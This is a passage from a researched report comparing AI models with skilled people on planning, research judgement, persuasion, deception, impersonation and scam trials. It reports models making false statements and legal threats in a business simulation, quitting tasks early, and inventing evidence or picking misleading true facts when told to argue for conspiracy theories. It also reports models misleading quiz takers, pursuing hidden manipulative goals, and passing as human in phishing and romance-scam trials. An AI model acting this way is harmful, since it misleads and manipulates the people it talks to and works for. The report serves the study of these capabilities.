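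Some of the difficulty is in finding a good strategy rather than carrying it out. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more of the 21 objectives when Epoch AI gave them a guide containing everything one experienced player could think of. A later guide with more specific step-by-step instructions helped more.

The comparison relies on very little human data. The "expert" score of 20 out of 21 comes from one experienced player's recollection of a recent game. Epoch AI guesses that newcomers would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on their first try, so the models probably start out ahead of many beginners. It had not yet measured how fast people improve, the most important comparison here, but more rigorous studies of human players were under way.

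The result may also be out of date. In the same month, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was under 8%, and GPT-6 Astra came out only in September. Given its success at ARC-AGI-3, the newest models would probably do better at Earthborne Rangers. The doubt is that an ARC-AGI-3 game gives a player evidence about its rules after nearly every move, whereas finding the best deck in Earthborne Rangers means comparing whole strategies across games that each take hours.

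### Running a simulated company

Simulated businesses come closer to the café. In *YC-Bench*, by He, Jain and colleagues (2026), an agent runs a start-up for one simulated year, with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and must cover a monthly payroll that grows with every completed job. About a third of the clients are traps. Once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures with them.

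Good decisions also take time to produce benefits. Repeated work for an honest client builds trust, which can halve the effort later jobs require. The agent sees only its notepad and the last 20 turns of its history, so it loses anything older that it didn't write down.

He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with the most money, $1.27 million on average. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, made $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the running cost, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven of the 12 finished with less than their starting capital on average. The three leaders usually settled on one or two clients early, took far more notes than most of the others, and wrote themselves explicit rules against the trap clients.

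These profits rank the models but do not show how they compare with humans, because no person played. The only outside comparison is a crude rule that always takes the best-paid contract and assigns everyone to it. The goal is also less open-ended than a café owner's, because the agent is told to maximise a sum of money and never has to decide what counts as doing well.

*YC-Bench* grew out of Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business. Mistakes show up faster in Vending-Bench, where a wrong price, for example, lowers sales the next day. Even so, every model in the original study fell into loops from which it rarely recovered, as He and colleagues recount. Some models made false statements, and some even made legal threats. The sums that models earn in the two simulations can't be meaningfully compared, because the businesses have different prices, costs and opportunities.

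### Planning puzzles

Pure planning puzzles have no hidden facts, so the solver only has to find the right sequence of moves. In SokoBench, which uses the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, models did worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Compounding errors alone would cause some decline. A solver that gets 97% of its moves right and cannot undo a mistake would finish 47% of 25-move puzzles and 22% of 50-move ones.

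PlanBench, from 2023, consists of problems such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries. Leading models did badly at producing and checking plans, which He and colleagues see as evidence that models may retrieve familiar plans instead of working out new ones. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make this explanation much less plausible for the newest models, because a model cannot retrieve a plan for a game whose rules it has yet to discover. Like sudoku, both kinds of puzzle are weak tests of open-ended planning.

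### Which failures persist

Endless loops, the most dramatic failure, have become less common among the best models. In *YC-Bench*, the top three models kept issuing commands and adjusting their notes throughout the simulated year. Weaker models still got stuck, though less dramatically. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn. It also accepted 12 jobs from trap clients and failed all 12, but still ended the year with a profit. GPT-5.4 Mini ran for thousands of turns and spent most of them reasoning without acting.

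Overcommitment varied even between models from the same company. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a sound rule on turn 7 to take one job at a time, then accepted four on turn 8. It averaged about seven jobs at once over that run, with a maximum of 16, and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. The benchmark's instructions partly explain this, because they tell the agent to run several jobs at once when possible, while also warning that employees split their effort between them. But Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only two jobs at once with the same instructions.

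Sonnet had more trouble keeping to a plan than making one. Grok 4.20 had a similar problem. It correctly noted that it had one month of money left, then took a job from a client for whom it had never completed one. Even Opus 4.6 went back to a client it had blacklisted, in August of one simulated year. More memory did not reliably help. When He and colleagues gave four models more of their history, three improved at 30 turns, but all four eventually got worse as the history grew longer.

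The newest models have improved most clearly at replanning, meaning revising a plan when the evidence counts against it. With a scaffold that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra began one ARC-AGI-3 maze with a simple route-finder. It added combat rules when it encountered guards, then a model of moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. However, the evidence for this improvement comes from short games with fixed rules, and the mid-2026 models in Earthborne Rangers kept making the same tactical mistakes through dozens of playthroughs.

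Models' tendency to stop early has lasted longer. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 long computer tasks, including software repair, scientific analysis and games. The best model, Grok 4.5, completed 28.3% of them in the October 2026 results. In 19% of the unfinished runs, the agent stopped on its own. On one legal task, seven models stopped with 80% to 87% of the credit and about 20 minutes left. The agents couldn't see the final checks, so a person might have stopped there too, but nobody tested people on these tasks. In Earthborne Rangers, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

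A much larger share of the unfinished runs, 79%, hit the 90-minute time limit while the agent was still working, typically with between 10% and 35% of the credit earned. Hitting the limit could mean that the agent planned badly or only that it was slow. Li and colleagues had also adjusted the tasks until they were hard for another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their results include GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still stop too soon.

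## Research judgement and other work with no quick check

Research judgement is the most direct test of open-ended planning that anyone has tried on language models. An agent running a simulated company is told to make money, but a scientist choosing her next project has to decide for herself which question deserves two years of work. She may not learn whether she chose well until long after she has finished.

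Research judgement is also hard to score. No program can tell a promising question from a dull one, so experts have to grade the answers, and they disagree. Waiting to see which projects succeed would settle some disagreements, but by then the models would be obsolete. Researchers have instead tested smaller pieces of judgement, such as designing a test, weighing an argument or planning an experiment. Models still do worse than experts on most of these, but the best models now plan experiments more efficiently than skilled people do.

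### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". These findings are compatible because a design can earn a passing grade without being one the staff would adopt.

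That is a demanding standard, because a useful design has to measure something METR cares about and add to what its staff already have, and outsiders know far less about both than the staff do. Experienced researchers elsewhere would probably fail fairly often too. Opus 5.5 might be close to them if nine in ten of their designs failed, but far behind if only one in ten did. The result is good evidence that models can't yet do this part of the METR staff's job, but weaker evidence about how they compare with skilled people in general.

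In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a benchmark from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is an example of such a test. It contains 560 texts, each taking a position in a field such as decision theory, philosophy or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts supplied 2,140 ratings of the arguments, according to Epoch AI. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

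The benchmark grades objections because experts who disagree about whether a position is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* gives this reason for the design of a dataset with the same structure.

Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the experts' ratings contain errors. Suppose two experts' ratings correlate at 0.64. If their errors are independent, someone who always saw an argument's true quality would correlate with either expert at 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A human expert taking the test faces the same noise as a model, so noise alone can't explain why models do worse. Shared opinions might explain some of the gap, since if the experts belong to the same school of thought, a model that departs from it loses marks even where it is right. LMCA allows only a limited check for this, because more than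 half of its arguments have just one expert rating.

Poor elicitation may also explain some of the gap. LMCA only prompts a model for its ratings, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides evidence that simple fine-tuning (a short period of further training) can bring out models' ability to evaluate such arguments.

Anthropic has tested judgement of research proposals with a benchmark called TASTE. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers rated them. Models then had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. Models did worse than the researchers, but with only 92 pairs, a score near 77% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

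The comparison also favours people, because the researchers could discuss their ratings and change them, and the models could not. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader asked whether the researchers had agreed more often than chance only after these discussions, and the reply was yes. An expert's first impression of a proposal may therefore be a poor guide to what other experts will think. Models that fail to predict the final verdict may do so partly because they had no discussion.

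### Planning experiments

*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, points the other way. It gives people and models a fixed research problem and measures how efficiently they choose experiments to solve it. The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused ninth. The task is to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one) from a pool about ten times as large, in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it then predicts unseen text in each language. Giving every language an equal share would mean repeating all the Zulu text between four and five times. Whoever plans the experiments has to decide whether that is wise, which web pages to throw out and what to try first.

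The planner, whether human or model, only describes experiments in words. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an AI chip), and reports the results. The agent isn't told whether the planner is a person or a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and last at most 120 hours. The planner sees scores on one dataset during the attempt, but the final score comes from a hidden dataset.

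Jaffe and Sherburn then calculate a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach score *s* / model's chip hours to reach score *s*

Here *s* is the final score of whichever attempt did worse. If an expert finishes with a score that the model had already reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes lower, at a score the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these multipliers, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

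This direct comparison does not count any improvement a model makes after passing the expert's best score. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure efficiency against Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result using Opus 5.0's own multiplier against the experts.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval extends down to 0.76, so the experts may still be ahead of it. Both models refused one of the eight tasks, leaving seven. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier often varies tenfold or more between tasks. An average of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 would be about twice as efficient as an expert on any given problem.

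The fixed coding agent removes programming skill from the comparison. Without it, a model with worse ideas could win by writing correct code faster than a tired human. But hiding the code from models might have held them back, so Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both the planning and the coding. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved when it only planned. They did not run this check on people, who may notice things while writing code that a report leaves out.

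The multiplier includes chip time but not thinking time. A model could write any amount between experiments, within the overall time limit. Even so, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including pay at $119 an hour.

The best human attempts were still better in one respect, because the people making them first measured how much results varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which is the obvious way to check whether a gain was luck. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and it tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

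Some better habits appeared when the scaffold encouraged them. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to produce at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during a running experiment. The model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, though the interval is wide enough to include no gain.

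### Why experiments go better than evaluations

Fast numerical feedback is an obvious possible explanation. *TasteVal* planners got a score for every submission, usually in under ten minutes, whereas people designing evaluations for METR had no score to check their work against. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by creating "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the planner got no scores and didn't know exactly how the scoring worked.

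| | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Removing the feedback roughly halved both multipliers, although with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts still had the scores. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion as Opus 5.0, its multiplier would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1, still level with those experts. The lack of a quick score therefore seems to matter, but probably not enough to explain why METR's staff found nothing they could use.

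Both models responded to the missing scores by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the real scores poorly. Designing a measure of progress is close to what METR asked for, except that in *TasteVal* somebody else had already decided what was worth measuring.

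This suggests a better explanation, which is that planning experiments and choosing questions are separate skills. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) calls them tactical and strategic taste, and compares them to deciding how to climb a mountain and deciding which mountain to climb. *TasteVal* measures only tactical taste. METR's evaluation task also involves much strategic taste, since even a flawless test of something unimportant isn't useful. No study has yet given the same models and the same experts both kinds of task, so this explanation remains an inference from tests that differ in several other ways.

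Lack of originality is a less convincing explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' submissions by how new their ideas were. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. About 72% of the human submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed the structure of a known component. The *TasteVal* tasks evidently reward good use of existing ideas, so we can't use them to judge who would be better at a problem that needs a new one.

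The choice of experts also matters. With 24 experts and eight tasks, there were about three per task, so the best of them would on average be at only the 75th percentile of the pool they came from. Opus 5.5 has therefore beaten a good researcher in the relevant field, which is a lower standard than beating the best one. METR's staff, by contrast, specialise in exactly the job they set the models.

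The experts also play different roles. They are the judges on LMCA and TASTE, so a model loses marks for disagreeing with them even when it is right. In *TasteVal* they are competitors, and a program decides whether they or the model did better. A model whose judgement was as good as the experts', but different from theirs, would look worse on the first two benchmarks than on the third.

### Whether open-ended skills improve more slowly

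Models are generally worse at work that nobody can check quickly, and few people in the field dispute this. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog makes the same point and introduces LMCA and two related benchmarks of conceptual reasoning. People disagree about how that gap is changing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If that is right, models could become superhuman at mathematics and programming while remaining mediocre planners for a long time.

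The writer Benjamin Todd disagrees. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he argues that this view confuses being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but probably still fast.

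The messy versions of *TasteVal*, which give no scores, show that models can do worse on messy work and still improve on it at least as quickly. Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0 were both about half as efficient without scores as with them, but from the first model to the second the multiplier rose about 9.5-fold without scores and 8-fold with them. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months, and at that rate a model half as efficient as another is only three months behind. The comparison with and without scores covers only two models and four tasks, so it is better as an illustration than as an estimate of the trend.

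Whether the gap is growing also depends on how one measures it. On METR's checkable tasks, the 50% horizon of public models is up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work imply a horizon of about two hours. Suppose both double every 3.6 months. The difference between them would grow from 25 hours to 50 and then 100, but the longer horizon would always be 13.5 times the shorter one, and the horizon for OpenAI's work would stay about 13 or 14 months behind. Only a growing ratio would show that models are improving more slowly on one kind of task than on the other.

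There is some evidence that the ratio is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is probably the best evidence for the gap, but it covers four months and compares measured results with an extrapolation. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

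Even within *TasteVal*, the speed of progress depends on the measure. Models' final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, and unlike the compute multiplier, they show no sign of accelerating. They grow about 1.8-fold in a year, compared with 16-fold for the multiplier since December. The same attempts can produce both results because improvements usually get harder to find as an attempt goes on. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny gain, a model that reaches the same score in half the time has a multiplier of 2, even if it finishes only slightly higher. A laboratory short of chips would value that saving, but one that wanted a better result would benefit much less.

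Models are improving slowly at predicting the results of experiments, another component of research judgement. A researcher who can do this well can skip experiments whose outcome is obvious. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between a crude guess, which repeats the previous score, and the estimated limit set by random variation. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

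It is harder to settle whether training on verifiable tasks also improves judgement. Todd argues that it does, and that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer. *TasteVal* gives this only modest support. AI companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, so its trend may partly be a by-product of general improvement. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their tasks easy to check, so progress on them is weak evidence of progress on work that nobody can score in ten minutes.

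METR's evaluation-design task is more relevant. The best grade on it rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it in a year, which suggests that models are improving at this skill. But these are only two grades on one type of task, and we can't tell how far apart they are or how much better a model must get before METR would use its work. METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, describes judgement tasks as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

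## Persuasion, impersonation and scam trials on human subjects

Persuasion is easier to measure than research judgement, because researchers can ask people their views before and after they talk to a person or a model. Each attempt takes an expert persuader only minutes, so a good human baseline costs far less than one for week-long engineering tasks. This is partly why some of the best comparisons between models and skilled people come from persuasion trials.

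*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest of these trials, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

### Language models against champion debaters

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a partner who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. Comparing the other groups with this one removes any drift in ratings that the arguments didn't cause.

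The AI persuaders were six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade by giving information. Their human opponents included random laypeople from an online recruitment platform and selected laypeople, who were roughly the top 10% of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. They also included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

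Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned about £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
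| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the original 56 debaters, 43 came back for about eight hours of coaching with a training tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their messages grew longer and more factual, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

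The study also estimated an effect for each person, because an average can hide an exceptional individual. These estimates show no sign of a human persuader who could reliably beat the models. The best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The method pulls uncertain individual results towards the group's average, and these results were very uncertain because each debater had only about 18 conversations. But without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, and chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as good as the AI.

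The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. The conversations took place over text chat, where canvassers probably aren't at their best, but they were still asking strangers to give to a cause they knew well.

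Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 of the participants in the first three experiments. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when people received a new bonus and another chance to give.

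### Skill or volume

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI in some conversations to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

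Per word, then, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models understand people more deeply or choose arguments more cleverly than expert persuaders do. It is still strong evidence about what models can achieve, because a campaign or a fraudster has no reason to slow a model down. Matching a champion is also impressive, especially since the debaters had about 16 hours of paid preparation, including the coaching, while the AI had only a prompt.

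The extra words seem to have helped mainly by adding checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjustment for this number, the remaining difference between AI and people was not statistically significant.

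But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. After coaching, debaters made 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more effective, perhaps because they chose ones that answered what the other person had just written.

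### Arguing for falsehoods

These experiments measured persuasion, so they bear on deception only indirectly. People can't simply be wrong about a policy position as they can about a fact, and nobody asked the models to leave people with false beliefs. Some of the claims were inaccurate, but people hardly noticed. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. So a persuader willing to lie seems to risk little in a conversation of a few minutes.

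A direct test needs questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Most had a chat partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the software secretly assigned the partner to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them successfully.

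When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when human persuaders did. These figures understate the difference, because people who took the quiz alone got 30% of the questions wrong. Deceptive advice from Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, from 70.2% to 55.1%, about twice the 7.8-point drop from deceptive human advice.

However, the human persuaders in Liu's study were ordinary online participants who could earn a bonus, similar to Hackenburg's random laypeople. In Hackenburg's trial, the AI's lead over coached champions was half its lead over random laypeople. Practised liars might likewise have done better than Liu's participants, but the study didn't test any.

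Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, which would leave a lead of about four by the last one. The decline came from the deceptive questions. When Claude argued for a wrong answer and quiz takers stayed confident in the right one, they later followed its advice in 60.5% of cases instead of 72.6%. Human persuaders lost almost no influence in the same situation. The experiment gave Claude no chance to plan a deception, so the decline is only weak evidence that models are bad at keeping one up. Claude had to lie on about half the questions, chosen at random, so it couldn't advise honestly and save its lie for the question that mattered, as a swindler would.

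Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's lead to its confident tone, measured by words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation with newer models and found that the AI used fewer of these words than people. Controlling for the words did not reduce the AI's lead, so volume looks like the more general cause.

The best evidence on deliberate falsehood by newer models comes from a study of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about 90% of the theories false. In the last of four experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence, and the results varied widely when the models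 had to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (0–100 scale) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so its result reflects its propensity to mislead and is little evidence of how well it could mislead if it tried. Among the other three, the model that made the fewest false claims persuaded people most. With three models this may be a coincidence, but it fits an earlier experiment in the series, in which GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments and still raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. GPT-4o didn't make the case in about 15% of the conversations with the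 instruction. When it did, it kept 64% of its usual effect, largely by picking true but misleading details. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will miss this kind of deception.

Truth still had some advantages. The models were more likely to change people's minds by a very large amount when they argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. No model significantly increased people's willingness to post in support of the theory, even when it had raised their belief in it.

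Costello and colleagues had no human persuaders, so their figures show what models can do but not whether a skilled liar would do better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also had no human persuaders. It gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third of the 10,101 participants, who were in the UK, the US and India, read information cards instead of talking to the model. The model usually changed more minds than the cards on policy and investments, but its results on health were mixed.

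Akbulut and colleagues also compared instructing the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with instructing it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, such tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses under the first instructions and 8.8% under the second, but the effect on people was about the same. The tactics seemed to help somewhat in the other two areas. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to estimate a model's influence.

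### Passing as a person

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is human. A model taking the test must pretend to be human from the first message. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that after five minutes judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, less often than they recognised real people as human.

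In a harder version, the judge talks to a person and a model at the same time and tries to pick the human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that, in experiments with nearly 500 people, judges picked GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, 73% of the time. Conversations lasted five minutes, or 15 in a replication. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judge could only guess. A score of 73% means that judges did perceive a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also objects to such results, arguing that a machine's optimal score should not exceed 50% and that success in a short, simple test shows only that a model can be optimised for that test.

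GPT-4.5 also needed the researchers to give it a detailed character to play. Without one, its score fell to 36%. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, concluded that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. His conclusion is a milder version of the older view that models could word a lie but not plan one.

A newer test, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), removed that help. GPT-5.2 was given a description of the game and wrote its own instructions for playing a human. The test was in Finnish, which has much less training text than English and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. The researchers expected the model to fail. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

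The small number of judges weakens this evidence. The model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, and small samples make such differences hard to detect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures extends to an accuracy of about 68%, so Finnish judges may still have some ability to spot the model. The software also hid two obvious clues by showing both answers at the same moment and matching the model's answer to the human's in length.

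The judges did worst when they relied on style and treated slang or a missing comma as a sign of a human author. They did better when they asked about personal experience or probed the known weaknesses of language models. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy in a later Turing test with 284 participants, which *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) draws on.

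None of these tests compares a model with a skilled human impostor, because the people in them were only being themselves, while a fraudster has to pass as somebody else. Earlier research of the kind that Segersven and Henttonen build on used human imitators and suggests that this is hard. Second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it difficult to pass as members of the Finnish majority. GPT-5.2 may already do this better in writing than many people could, but nobody has given both the same test.

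Speech was much harder for the models of 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of short recorded conversations in Chinese and English. Listeners took the nine speech systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. They recognised real people in 87% of English recordings and 70% of Chinese ones. The systems' words made sense, but their rhythm and emotional expression revealed that they were not human. Li and colleagues had evened out the pauses and removed many conversations with interruptions, which probably helped the systems.

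In October 2026, about a year after those results, the American company Tavus announced a video system that could pass for a person. In the company's own test, 26 of 54 people (48%) took the system for a real person after a one-minute call, compared with 2.4% for Tavus's previous system, according to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026). The call was very short, and Tavus had good reason to choose favourable conditions, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that people can still recognise a machine by its voice or face.

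### Phishing and romance scams

Trials of fraud itself are much smaller, partly because researchers can't ethically take people's money. Some have tested phishing, in which fraudulent messages lure people into clicking a link or giving up a password. In the best-known comparison, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 participants. Fully automated AI emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts, while generic emails got 12%. With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for AI and expert emails could easily differ by 20 points in either direction. The fraudster also usually needs the victim to do something more harmful than click, such as give up a password.

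Romance scams depend on building trust over time, so they are closer to the fraud on the accounts clerk, where the deceiver has to keep a story straight. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) compared an AI agent with human operators in week-long text conversations. The participants did not know that one of their contacts was a machine. They trusted the agent more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators. There were only 22 participants, so the gap is about six people.

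Even so, the trial weakens the view that models can lie only briefly. The GPT-4 studies behind that view typically tested a single reply or a short game. In this trial, a model kept up a false identity for days and did better than people. But it played a friendly stranger making a harmless request, which is far easier than playing one who wants a victim's savings, and many real romance scams last much longer than a week.

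### What short text conversations leave out

Most of these trials made it hard for people to check what they heard. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues kept participants in the browser window so they wouldn't discover that the organisations in the experiment were invented. The accounts clerk in the false-invoice case can ring the real supplier, ask a colleague or wait until tomorrow. A deceiver has to plan for all of this, which may be the hardest part of a long fraud. Trials that prevent checking don't measure that skill in either models or people.

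Participants also had little to lose. People are much more careful with their savings than with part of a £1 bonus, even though the choice to give it away was real, and volunteers in a university study have good reason to think that nobody will seriously harm them. They had also agreed to talk to a stranger, whereas a fraudster first has to get a reply. The results may therefore overstate how easily a model or a person could deceive someone outside a study. They would distort the comparison between the two only if caution protected people better against one than the other, as might happen if suspicious people took long, instant replies as a sign of a machine.

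A single conversation also can't show the effect of months of contact, which could build trust but would also give a liar more chances to slip up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether further conversations would sustain or strengthen the AI's effect on opinions. The persuaders in their trial were also strangers to the people they talked to, so it can't show how a model would compare with a friend, a doctor or anyone else the target already trusts.

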